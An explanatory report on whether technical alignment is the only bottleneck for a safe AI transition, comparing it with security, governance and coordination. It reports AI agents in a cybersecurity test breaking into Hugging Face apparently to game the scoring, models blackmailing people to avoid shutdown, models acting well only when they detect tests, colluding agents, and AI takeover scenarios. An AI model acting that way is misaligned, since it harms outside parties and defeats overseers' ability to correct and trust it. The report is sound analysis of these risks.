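# Is technical alignment the one bottleneck for a safe AI transition, or one of several necessary conditions?

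## What has to go right, and what it means for one thing to be the bottleneck

In a safe AI transition, humanity develops AI systems that exceed humans at most tasks and avoids catastrophes such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. People who work on this disagree about what stands in the way. Some think the only bottleneck is technical alignment, meaning methods for making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend, and for checking that it does. They expect the other problems to be solved once those methods exist, so they would put any spare effort into alignment. Others consider alignment one of several requirements. They think a world with excellent alignment methods could still suffer a catastrophe if someone stole the systems, governed them badly or rushed to release them before a rival did.

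Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that people who fear an AI takeover used to place it perhaps a decade away and now mostly speak of the next few years. Recent results from the most capable systems explain part of the change. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers dating from 1859. He wrote that the company's model Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A day later, volunteers who had run the proof through several independent checking programs certified it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Earlier that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates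 AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, probably mostly because of AI itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval for that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it found only a small speed-up on a similar measure of its own models, although its agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March.

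### Four conditions, and how each could fail

Alignment fails when a system does something its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it, or do not notice in time. This has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigators concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The attack fits the term "bounded misalignment", which Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, uses for today's failures in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, August 2026). He means that the model goes wrong in some way connected with its task, and does not covertly pursue an unrelated goal of its own. He does not rule out that the covert kind will appear as systems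 improve, and he thinks the bounded kind could do great harm once people use AI for high-stakes work.

The second half of the definition of alignment is checking, and AI help with that may arrive late. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task in one set of tests is thin evidence, but it suggests that AI may not speed up checking as much as it speeds up coding and mathematics.

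Security means preventing the theft of the most capable systems and the know-how behind them. OpenAI restricts a model named GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. The approval process works only while the model stays on computers that OpenAI controls. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copied the file could run the model without approval. Alignment would not necessarily help, because a system that reliably does what its user intends would also do what the thief intends, unless its developers had built in refusals that the thief could not remove.

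Governance covers the laws, institutions and company rules that decide who may build and use advanced AI, for what, and who can hold them accountable. Barak's example of failure is a government that uses AI systems against its political opponents, which could happen even if every system worked exactly as its user intended. Human officials ordered to do this might leak the order, blow the whistle or resign, but the AI systems would not. He writes that the US Congress and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch, so they may be unable to restrain it.

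Whether a properly aligned system would refuse the order depends on what "aligned" means. If it means "acts for the good of humanity", alignment includes much of governance, and it starts to look like the only thing that matters partly because of the definition. If it means doing what developers or users intend, it leaves open whose intentions the system should follow, and which ones. This report uses the narrower meaning from here on.

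Coordination is whatever lets rival developers and rival states be careful without losing out to one another. Suppose a company or state project training one of the most capable AI systems is halfway through testing a new model when its leaders hear that a competitor will release one in three weeks. They believe, perhaps rightly, that their own half-tested model is the safer of the two, so they release it. The competitor's leaders have heard a similar rumour and reason the same way. Neither developer is reckless, but two half-tested systems are now in use. Competition already has milder effects. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions, saying its purpose was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping such information from rivals may well be the careful thing to do, but it also keeps it from legislators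 and the public.

The borders between the four are loose. A theft can start a race, and a law can force rivals to coordinate.

### Necessary, sufficient, binding

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the outcome on its own. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for a forest fire but not sufficient. Both sides of the debate can agree that alignment is necessary for a safe AI transition. They disagree about what happens to the other conditions once alignment is achieved.

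On the single-bottleneck model, one condition decides the outcome because meeting it leads to the others being met. For instance, an aligned and very capable system might help its owners secure their computers and negotiate with their rivals. On the necessary-conditions model, several conditions must all hold, and meeting one does not ensure the rest. The disagreement is therefore about cause and effect, and showing how bad a world without alignment would be cannot settle it.

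The binding constraint is the condition whose improvement would most raise the chance of success at a given time. For a forest fire, it is dry wood when the forest is soaked with rain and a spark after two months of drought. Oxygen is necessary in both cases, but more of it would make no difference. Someone who calls alignment the bottleneck may mean that solving it would be enough for a safe transition, or only that it is the binding constraint now. The weaker claim is consistent with there being several necessary conditions, since a person can put all their effort into alignment today and expect to move to security or governance later.

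### Why the same view goes by two names

Much of the literature describes these models as "conjunctive" or "disjunctive". A conjunctive claim requires several things to all happen, and a disjunctive claim requires only one of them. But the same view of AI risk is conjunctive or disjunctive depending on whether the speaker is describing success or catastrophe.

Take two conditions, A and B, and suppose that a safe transition needs both. Let A have a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.5. These figures, like all the others in the worked examples, are invented for illustration. Suppose also that the two are independent, so that learning whether one holds gives no information about the other. Four things can happen:

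| A | B | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | success |
| holds | fails | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | ruin |
| fails | holds | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | ruin |
| fails | fails | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | ruin |

Success takes up one row and has a probability of 0.4. Ruin takes up the other three, which add up to 0.6. (Adding the two failure probabilities, 0.2 and 0.5, would give 0.7 because it counts the last row twice.) Success is conjunctive, meaning it needs both A and B, so ruin is disjunctive, meaning not-A or not-B is enough. By De Morgan's laws, the same holds for any number of necessary conditions, so the failure of any one of them is enough for ruin.

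*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a topic page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, distinguishes two kinds of risk model. In a conjunctive model, disaster requires several conditions together, so it can be no likelier than the least likely of them. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions brings disaster, so it is at least as likely as the likeliest of them. The page's conjunctive example is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who in a 2021 report broke existential risk from power-seeking AI into six conditions, all of which must be true for the catastrophe to occur. Its disjunctive example is Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment.

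Soares's *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), posted under the name So8res, is largely a list of things that he says must all go right for humanity to survive. He calls ruin disjunctive because any one of these failures would be enough to cause it. He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%, not counting misuse.

Carlsmith and Soares, on the other hand, do differ in substance. They disagree about whether it is disaster or survival that requires many conditions to hold. Suppose there are six independent conditions, each with a probability of 0.8, so that the probability of all six holding is 0.8^6, or about 0.26. The probability of disaster is then 0.26 if disaster requires all six, but 0.74 if survival does. Splitting the conditions more finely also lowers the product, unless the author estimates how likely each condition is given that the earlier ones hold.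 An author who forgets to do this can make survival look hopeless or disaster look remote.

Both kinds of model simplify, as the EA Forum contributors point out, and a real disaster might follow if A and B are both true, or if C is. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that developers build a misaligned system and a 0.4 chance that they fail to notice the misalignment, so the chance of a catastrophe by this route is 0.2. Add an independent 0.1 chance that someone steals an aligned system and uses it to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 0.28, and alignment research addresses only part of it.

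The answer can also depend on whether we ask about one project or all of them. *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, an essay labelled "speculative", treats the risk from any single project to build human-level AI as conjunctive and fairly unlikely, and the risk from all such projects over time as disjunctive and so likelier. If each project had a 5% risk (an invented figure), the chance of at least one disaster across twenty independent projects would be about 64%. On this picture, an alignment method has to work, and people have to use it, in every project, unless something limits the number of projects.

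### One more unit of effort

Suppose one more unit of effort is available, such as a year of a researcher's time, a grant, or a person's career. Where should it go?

Marginal value is the change in the chance of success produced by one more unit of effort. A condition can be important, or even the binding constraint, and still have low marginal value. With A at 0.8 and B at 0.5, B is the binding constraint, since raising it by 0.1 lifts the chance of success to 0.48, while the same rise in A lifts it only to 0.45. But if the available effort would barely raise B, it may do more good on A.

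Funders can also choose between targeted and broad work. Targeted work aims to improve one condition, for example by developing alignment methods or protecting model weights from theft. Broad work improves several conditions at once, through better institutions, better forecasting or a wider understanding of the risk. It will usually improve each condition less, but its funders don't need to know in advance which condition will be the bottleneck.

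Effort on one condition can also damage another. Barak's main worry about proposed safeguards is that they will do this. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted parties makes misuse harder but concentrates power in their hands, while wide distribution does the reverse. His own guess is that if the transition goes badly, it will be a "hot mess" of many failures with no single cause. If he is right, that counts against staking everything on a single condition.

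Where additional work would help most also depends on what other people are already doing. At OpenAI, documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any of the company's major research areas, and the growth picked up after the Hugging Face attack. This may be a sign that people close to the technology see alignment as the gap, but it could equally mean that the next alignment researcher will add less than the last one did, and less than a security engineer or lawyer in a role nobody has filled.

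## The case that technical alignment is the one binding constraint

Someone who puts all their spare effort into alignment is relying on four claims:

1. Without alignment, advanced AI ends in catastrophe whatever else people do.
2. Alignment is the hardest of the conditions and the furthest from being met.
3. Once alignment is met, the others will be met too, because people will want to use a method that works and because aligned AI can help with everything else.
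4. More effort on alignment makes success more likely.

If all four are true, the next grant or year of work should go to alignment. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) state the core of this argument in order to dispute it. They imagine a sceptic who argues that only alignment needs work now. The sceptic's argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than human experts at nearly every mental task. If it is badly misaligned, it will take over and no other preparation will have mattered. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve their other problems.

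### Catastrophe without alignment

The best-known defender of the first claim is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares also works. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect the first sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gives a shorter version. It begins with the claim that AI able to do science at a human level would very soon far outdo human scientists, and then discusses the nature of difficult goals.

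Most plans that would achieve some superhuman feat of technology, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer, would include gathering resources and removing threats, because these steps help with almost any ambitious goal. Humans need resources that the plans could use, and they might build a rival AI, so most of the plans would kill people even though none has that as its goal. MIRI argues that current training methods will produce systems that behave more like a plan picked at random from this set than like a group of decent and brilliant humans.

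Yudkowsky adds that the usual remedies would fail. Engineers normally learn from their mistakes, but they get no second attempt if the first serious mistake with a powerful enough system kills everyone. A careful developer also can't prevent the danger by refusing to build the system. Yudkowsky guessed that within two years of one developer being able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. A weak, harmless system would not stop them, so he thinks somebody has to align one powerful enough to stop them.

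This is also why Yudkowsky thinks governance cannot substitute for alignment. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* proposed studying the "alignment interface", its term for the boundary between any two systems with different goals, such as a company and a government or a developer and its AI. Yudkowsky commented that the boundary between developers and their AI is far harder and deadlier than all the others. He wrote that governance work could not succeed without a technical solution, which nobody had, though it might leave the world better placed to use one if it turned up.

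How far "no survival without alignment" is a factual claim depends again on what "alignment" means. It is almost true by definition in Yudkowsky's sense, because he counts any strategy that leaves a good chance of survivors as a solution. He would settle for a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. If alignment means making systems do what their developers or users intend, the claim could be false, because there are other ways to survive. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* names two. People could avoid the problem by never building superintelligent agents, or "handle" it by building them but using them only for a few tasks, such as mathematics, or only under very tight restrictions. But Carlsmith thinks people may well build such agents quite soon, and the claim looks much stronger if they do and give them wide freedom to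 act.

### How far off alignment is

In 2023, MIRI argued that alignment was the hardest condition to meet, and that nobody knew how to do it or had a much better idea than ten years earlier. In its view, developers cannot inspect a trained model and choose its goals. They can only reward behaviour that stands in for what they want, and some of the behaviour they most want to prevent is too dangerous to provide examples of. MIRI also pointed to the history of safety-critical software, in which secure versions of a program usually arrive long after insecure ones. It thought that each difficulty might be soluble separately but that the combination was very bad news.

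The evidence since then has been more encouraging. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, reports results from the company's main measure of alignment, which he calls automated auditing. One AI system tries to get the model to misbehave, for example by putting it in a scenario where it could prevent its imminent shutdown by harming people. A second system judges the transcript. On this test, the Claude models released in September 2025 did much better than those released in May, and the November model did better again. Models from OpenAI and Google improved over the same period.

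A model might behave well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of this inside the model, found that one training dataset was causing much of it, and removed the dataset. The resulting model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned. Leike's best guess is that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement, though he calls the measure "very imperfect" and says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

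The simplicity of the remedies impressed him most. In earlier tests, models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. A modest amount of new training material reduced that kind of behaviour to nearly zero, and it has stayed there.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) describes researchers who have drawn strong conclusions from progress of this kind. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that models absorb an understanding of human values from the human writing they train on. He also thinks progress is smooth enough for developers to fail many times and learn from it, which contradicts Yudkowsky's claim that there will be no second attempt. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes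 human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment.

MIRI had already answered the point about human writing by arguing that a system can predict humans very well without resembling them, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being one. A system can also understand human values without acting on them, although the audits suggest that current models do some of both. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, who leads another alignment team at Anthropic, says he thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but he doesn't think this settles the matter.

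Leike says the same. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once models act in ways that people cannot follow, improving them will be like trying to raise a test score without seeing the questions. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks with no clear-cut right answer, and made little progress. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) adds that models do become more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four months after that post.

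Leike remains optimistic because he thinks humans don't have to align superintelligence themselves. They only have to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He argues that this system can find any way to align superintelligence that humans could have found, and that researchers will still be able to check its work at this stage. A commenter on the post points out that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and none of them will catch it.

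The claim that alignment is the condition furthest from being met also depends on how much progress the other conditions have made. If governance and coordination have barely moved since 2022, the progress on alignment weakens the claim, even if alignment remains very hard. The claim now looks doubtful for today's models. For systems that humans can't follow, no one has anything to test, and Leike, Hubinger and Yudkowsky would all call alignment unsolved.

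### Whether more effort helps

In 2023, the usual argument for the fourth claim was that alignment was solvable and badly neglected. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum post from that year, says that far fewer people worked on it than outsiders assumed.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a more recent version. He thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try" and could fall to about 7%. But for that figure he assumes political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work. His estimate is therefore better evidence that effort matters than that alignment research would be enough without the politics.

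More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026). The company asked Claude to act as a researcher and fix ten known faults in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude repeatedly changed the models' training and measured the results. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between a model's starting score and a perfect one. On deception, Claude's best method closed 85% of the gap, against 20% for human researchers. Claude found a fix for all ten faults without making the models less capable. The fixes also worked on tests Claude had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had practised on.

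These faults were already known and measurable, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Within those limits, the result shows that effort improves alignment. It is less clear that adding one more human researcher makes much difference. If an AI system can run the experiments, progress may be limited by computing power, or by a shortage of people who can tell which faults nobody has thought to measure. Leike mentions an informal poll in which Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. That could mean that each remaining researcher now achieves more, or that the work needs fewer researchers.

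### If the bottleneck is time

MIRI believes that alignment is necessary and extremely hard, but it concluded that the next unit of effort should go elsewhere. Its 2023 summary says its author would be "outright optimistic" if human-level AI were 200 years away. Yudkowsky, too, thought that people could solve alignment given a century and unlimited retries. If that is right, humanity lacks time, and getting more of it depends on whether governments are willing to stop the race.

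MIRI had spent most of its existence on technical research, but in January 2024 it announced a change of course in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) set out the new aim of persuading the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. MIRI believed that "nothing less than this" would prevent disaster. In his comment on the Prague group's post, Yudkowsky had dismissed getting major governments on board as politically unrealistic, but two years later his own institute made it the main objective.

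The reasoning holds if its premises are true. The less likely alignment research seems to succeed in the time available, the less another researcher can add, and the more worthwhile it is to try to get extra time. So pessimism about alignment is a good reason to fund alignment research only if the work could still succeed before the deadline. On this version of the single-bottleneck model, the binding constraint is political will.

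Anyone who argues that a halt is the one bottleneck also needs a reason to think that the other conditions would follow from it. A halt only provides time, which somebody has to use to solve alignment, and somebody has to enforce the halt while computer chips and published methods keep improving. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that if the leading developers all held back, they would only postpone the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. But a group of governments able to enforce a worldwide halt could probably also deal with stolen models and corporate races.

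A single company cannot bring about the halt. In a September 2026 post, OpenAI called for "extreme caution" and said it would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. Holding back would give OpenAI time, but it would give the world time only if OpenAI's competitors also stopped or were far enough behind.

### Whether the rest would follow

The argument that the other conditions will be met without separate effort has two parts. The first is that people will use an alignment method that works, because almost nobody wants to lose control of their own AI. Carlsmith points out that even a reckless developer has this incentive, so others may be able to persuade it by giving it better information about the risks or sharing techniques that make caution easier. This argument is strongest when the method adds little burden. If the method causes long delays, a developer may convince itself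 that it doesn't need it. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks safe AI is possible but will not come about without regulation.

The second part of the case is that aligned AI could do much of the remaining work. Carlsmith calls this help "transition benefits". A well-directed superintelligence could help design the next generation of systems safely, or warn that it does not know how. It could also help people deal with less cautious developers, govern AI better and decide wisely what to do next.

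Alignment might also make agreements easier to reach. Many AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if a rival country could verify that a model follows its rules, it could better judge how threatening the model is, which could make a treaty possible. This is perhaps the most promising way for alignment to help countries coordinate, but it depends on outside verification, which seems to be the slowest-moving part of alignment.

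Carlsmith is the best source on the value of this help, but he does not accept that alignment is therefore enough. By his definition, someone has solved the problem once they can safely get the main benefits of superintelligence and nobody has yet lost control. He warns that disaster could still follow soon afterwards if a rogue AI is already loose, if the careful developer has too little power compared with reckless ones, or if the solution is too slow to keep up in a race. He writes that solving alignment in this sense is "very much not enough" and that "other conditions are required as well". His definition also does not cover how people use the help, so a totalitarian government that gets safe access to superintelligence and uses it badly has still solved the problem.

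MacAskill and Moorhouse's main objection is about timing. They agree that some problems can wait. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, there is little point in paying for more manual searching today. But other problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country or an AI company. The group would then control superintelligence when it arrived, and nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this risk to come before that of an AI takeover, because it is easier for an AI to help people who already have power than to seize power from scratch.

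Some opportunities also close early. Governments are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and are likely to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. Before advanced AI arrives, countries don't know which of them will end up ahead, so they may accept limits that the eventual winner would refuse. How much this timing matters depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it.

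People discussing how to reduce AI risk on forums have also worried that aligned AI might speed up the wrong things. Developers might build a trustworthy system of about human ability that is much better at making AI more capable than at alignment research, diplomacy or judgment. Each new generation of AI would then arrive before people had worked out how to live with the last one.

There is some reason to expect this, since a quick test can show whether software runs faster but not whether a treaty is wise. Leike's team made the least progress on tasks that have no such test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models can speed up alignment research as much as they speed up the development of their successors. The results on the ten known faults suggest that they can where researchers have a score to aim at.

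The better reply to this worry is that researchers can work on the imbalance directly, by training AI systems to reason well about questions whose answers can't be scored. That is still technical research, though not quite what most people mean by alignment. A weaker reply is that most conflicts are about scarce resources, so AI that makes everyone richer would make cooperation easier. But people also fight over ideas, and trade doesn't always prevent war. Russia invaded Ukraine despite extensive trade with Europe, and China and Taiwan trade heavily while the risk of war remains.

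Finally, easier alignment would not necessarily strengthen the claim that technical alignment is the one binding constraint. Leike notes that the simple interventions that make Claude behave well could also make it malicious, and that it would be "pretty easy" to produce an equally capable evil version.

Defenders can respond by setting a higher standard for alignment. Carlsmith uses the term "complete alignment" for AI that fully shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection. An AI like that would presumably refuse to help a dictator, and the other conditions might well follow from it. But complete alignment is less likely to be achieved in time, because it is a much harder target than the one Leike reports progress on. Carlsmith also does not think it is needed to get the main benefits of superintelligence.

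### What the argument rests on

This is an argument for a single bottleneck only because it claims that the rest will follow once alignment is solved. Someone can accept that unaligned AI would be catastrophic and that alignment is the hardest condition, and still believe that several conditions must hold. In *Alignment is not enough*, Chan assumes that alignment is necessary and argues that AI could go badly even with it. *Alignment is not all you need* likewise lists coordination and the distribution of power among the problems that would remain after alignment is solved.

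The advantage of improving the odds of alignment depends on how likely everything else is to go right, as some invented figures show. If alignment has a 0.2 chance of success and, given alignment, everything else has a 0.9 chance of going right, the overall chance of a safe transition is 0.18. Raising the chance of alignment by 0.1 adds 0.09 to that, while raising the chance of everything else by 0.1 adds only 0.02. If everything else has only a 0.3 chance, the overall chance is 0.06. Alignment is still necessary and still the least likely condition, but raising its chance by 0.1 now adds 0.03, compared with 0.02 for everything else.

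If alignment research is so crowded that a unit of effort there achieves half as much as it would elsewhere, alignment is still the better choice in the first case, at 0.045 against 0.02, but the worse choice in the second, at 0.015 against 0.02. Alignment is equally necessary and equally difficult in both cases, which differ only in how likely the other conditions are to be met if alignment is solved.

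## How other conditions were added to the list, 2014 to 2026

The value of alignment work depends partly on how likely the other conditions for a safe AI transition are to be met, so any estimate of that value depends on which conditions someone includes. Most people start from an earlier list and add whatever seems to be missing. Between 2014 and 2026, the lists grew from one central problem to a dozen or more requirements. Some reasons for adding a condition are evidence that it is necessary, while others only explain why somebody thought of it.

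### From one project to the politics around it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how the people who build the first superintelligence could control it. He thought AI would probably not take decades to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, and might take only days. If it happened quickly, the first project to get there could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate the world. The future would then depend on the goals of a single system.

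Bostrom wrote a chapter on worlds with many competing superintelligences, and he warned that rival projects might neglect safety to stay ahead. He recommended that they collaborate. Races worried him mainly because they would leave the winner less time to solve the control problem.

In *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, proposed a research programme on the politics of AI. He asked how quickly AI might advance and who would have it, how companies and governments would compete over it, and what institutions people would choose if they could cooperate. The dangers he described included lost jobs, markets controlled by a few firms, stronger totalitarian governments, instability between the major powers and a race that sacrifices safety. Most of these do not require misaligned AI. However, Dafoe did not claim that humanity had to get every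 answer right to survive.

### Many systems and many owners

Bostrom's central scenario has one system and, in effect, one owner. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, consider what happens with several systems and several owners. They call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the world at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it. Such a system would not need human-level intelligence, so the danger could arrive well before superintelligence.

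Critch and Krueger think of using AI as delegation. In the simplest case, one person or group hands a task to one system. The other three cases are one person with several systems, several people with one system, and several people with several systems. Of their 29 research directions, 12 concern the simplest case and 17 the others.

The simplest case might not be enough if, for example, two rival states each put an AI system in charge of missile defence. Even if each system faithfully followed its own government's instructions, one could move its missiles as a precaution, and the other could take this for the start of an attack and move its own. The crisis could then escalate before diplomats had time to intervene. Making either system more obedient to its own government might not help.

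Critch and Krueger also list five ways in which people might release a misaligned prepotent system. Its developers might not notice that it is misaligned, which is a failure of alignment research. They might underestimate its power, release it by accident or release it on purpose, or several developers might fail to coordinate. Social conditions such as races between developers, or a loss of human abilities as people come to rely on machines, make such releases more likely. Critch and Krueger thought that some ethical questions, such as fairness and accountability, could become questions of survival if AI comes to affect the whole world.

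Five years later, Hammond, Chan and colleagues, more than forty authors in all, developed this line of thought into a catalogue of risks in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They distinguish miscoordination, where AI agents share a goal but fail to work together, from conflict, where their goals differ, and collusion, where agents cooperate although people want them to compete. For example, pricing programs that each serve one shop might all settle on high prices, even though every program does what its owner wants. Citing Critch and Krueger among others, they argue that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge.

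Hammond and colleagues think researchers had neglected these risks partly because groups of advanced agents were still rare, and partly because even one agent posed unsolved problems. Because such groups are rare, the evidence for these risks is also limited. Hammond and colleagues can point to AI agents that trade assets worth millions of dollars or recommend actions to military commanders, but they must extrapolate from these examples to a global catastrophe.

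The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supplied some of the missing evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents acted as a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. This supports the worry that groups of agents can behave in ways nobody planned. It is less relevant to conflict between agents with different owners, because OpenAI owned all of these agents.

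### What a careful project would need

In a July 2022 post under the username So8res, Soares imagined a well-meaning organisation that wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, and use it to make the world safe. He then listed what would have to go right.

**The state of the world**

- Some way of deploying AGI exists that would keep the world from destruction, and it works with early systems that people know how to align.
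- At least one leading organisation knows of such a strategy and accepts it.
- At least one leading organisation has time to build an AGI, align it and use it. Soares thinks this very probably requires either a single capable organisation for several years, or capable organisations that are all cautious and put little pressure on each other.
- No government or other authority blunders in a way that stops a group from saving the world with AGI.

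**Technical alignment**

- Some people see alignment as their job, and their work is central to how developers build AGI.
- They spot every lethal problem early enough to solve it.
- They work on the problems in a productive way.
- Their results build on one another, or the problems don't need long sequences of work, or the teams have a lot of time.
- They do much of the work with no AGI to study, or the world avoids deploying a misaligned AGI until they finish.

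**The internal dynamics of the organisation**

- The teams that first get AGI care about alignment in the right way. Soares's counterexample is a team that thinks it only has to raise the AGI with kindness.
- The organisation can tell real solutions from fake ones, despite technical disagreement and immense pressure.
- Its staff notice warning signs and have enough standing to make others listen.
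- The team does not split up in a way that spreads the technology to other organisations.
- It does not leak the technology, on purpose or by accident, while developing it.
- It does not leak insights earlier on, since a bigger lead might mean three years to work out alignment instead of six months.

Soares says the list is incomplete. He leaves misuse out of both the list and his estimate of a more than 90% chance of ruin, because he expects that if humanity gets past all these hurdles, the people in charge will be fairly reasonable and the remaining risks moderate. Someone who shares Barak's worry about a government turning AI on its opponents would include misuse.

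The list is longer than Bostrom's but still centres on one project. Rivals matter because they might hurry that project, and governments appear only as possible obstacles to it. Soares also assumes that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, as a commenter on the post complained. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human reasoning is poor compared with what is possible. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed some 2,500 years of human knowledge of the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. Bensinger called this a strong hint but not a proof, since science depends on physical data in a way that Go does not. If Bensinger is wrong, Soares's list omits the ability to stop a rogue AI, which could rescue a world in which other conditions fail.

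Alex Lintz, who had discussed the model with Soares, published a simpler version the same year. Its three pillars are technical alignment, safety-conscious decisions about deployment, and coordination between the organisations that could deploy AGI. Lintz scores the pillars together out of 100 points, and strong success on one can make up for weakness on another. Governments have a more useful role than in Soares's list. Full success on coordination would mean near-unanimous international agreement that deploying unaligned AGI would be disastrous, with strict controls on the computing power needed to build it.

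Lintz illustrates the pillars with short scenarios, including one in which alignment and decision-making partly succeed but coordination fails. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other companies form a coalition that is far ahead of everyone else, and its leaders can tell a true solution to alignment from a false one. The US government then breaks up the coalition for violating antitrust law, and one of the former partners deploys early because it fears that the others will.

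In another, the US government dominates AI and shuts down competing projects as they appear. Its own project is fairly responsible and holds back its AGI for years while researchers work around the clock on safety. They find no reliable way to align the system or to check whether it is safe. After a decade of delay and growing public pressure, the project's leader says he is fairly sure the AGI won't kill everyone, but he is wrong. Here coordination and careful decisions bought time, but the technical work failed.

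Lintz invented the scenarios to fit his categories, so they show that each pillar could be the missing one, but not how likely that is. The antitrust worry turned out to be realistic. In 2026 Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support.

Lintz also assumed that deploying an unaligned AGI means doom. Some of his readers thought AI might advance more gradually, so that people could control the first generations by restricting their uses. They proposed further conditions, including competent states, cybersecurity, and the ability to detect and fight power-seeking AI agents.

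### MIRI adds political will

Time is a recurring concern in both Soares's list and Lintz's scenarios, and Soares's own institute, MIRI, came to see gaining more of it as the main task. MIRI had changed direction before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. In 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun three years earlier had "largely failed".

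MIRI turned towards policy in 2023 and announced the change a few months later. MIRI (2024) gave two reasons. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of them think dangerous AI was closer. They had also become more hopeful about politics, because the public and policymakers had responded more sensibly to warnings than they expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking participants for their probability of doom.

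MIRI's preferred policy is an international halt until humanity understands AI drastically better and can keep the systems away from malicious or careless people. The second requirement makes security a condition even in the plan of an organisation best known for worrying about alignment. If governments won't agree to a halt yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

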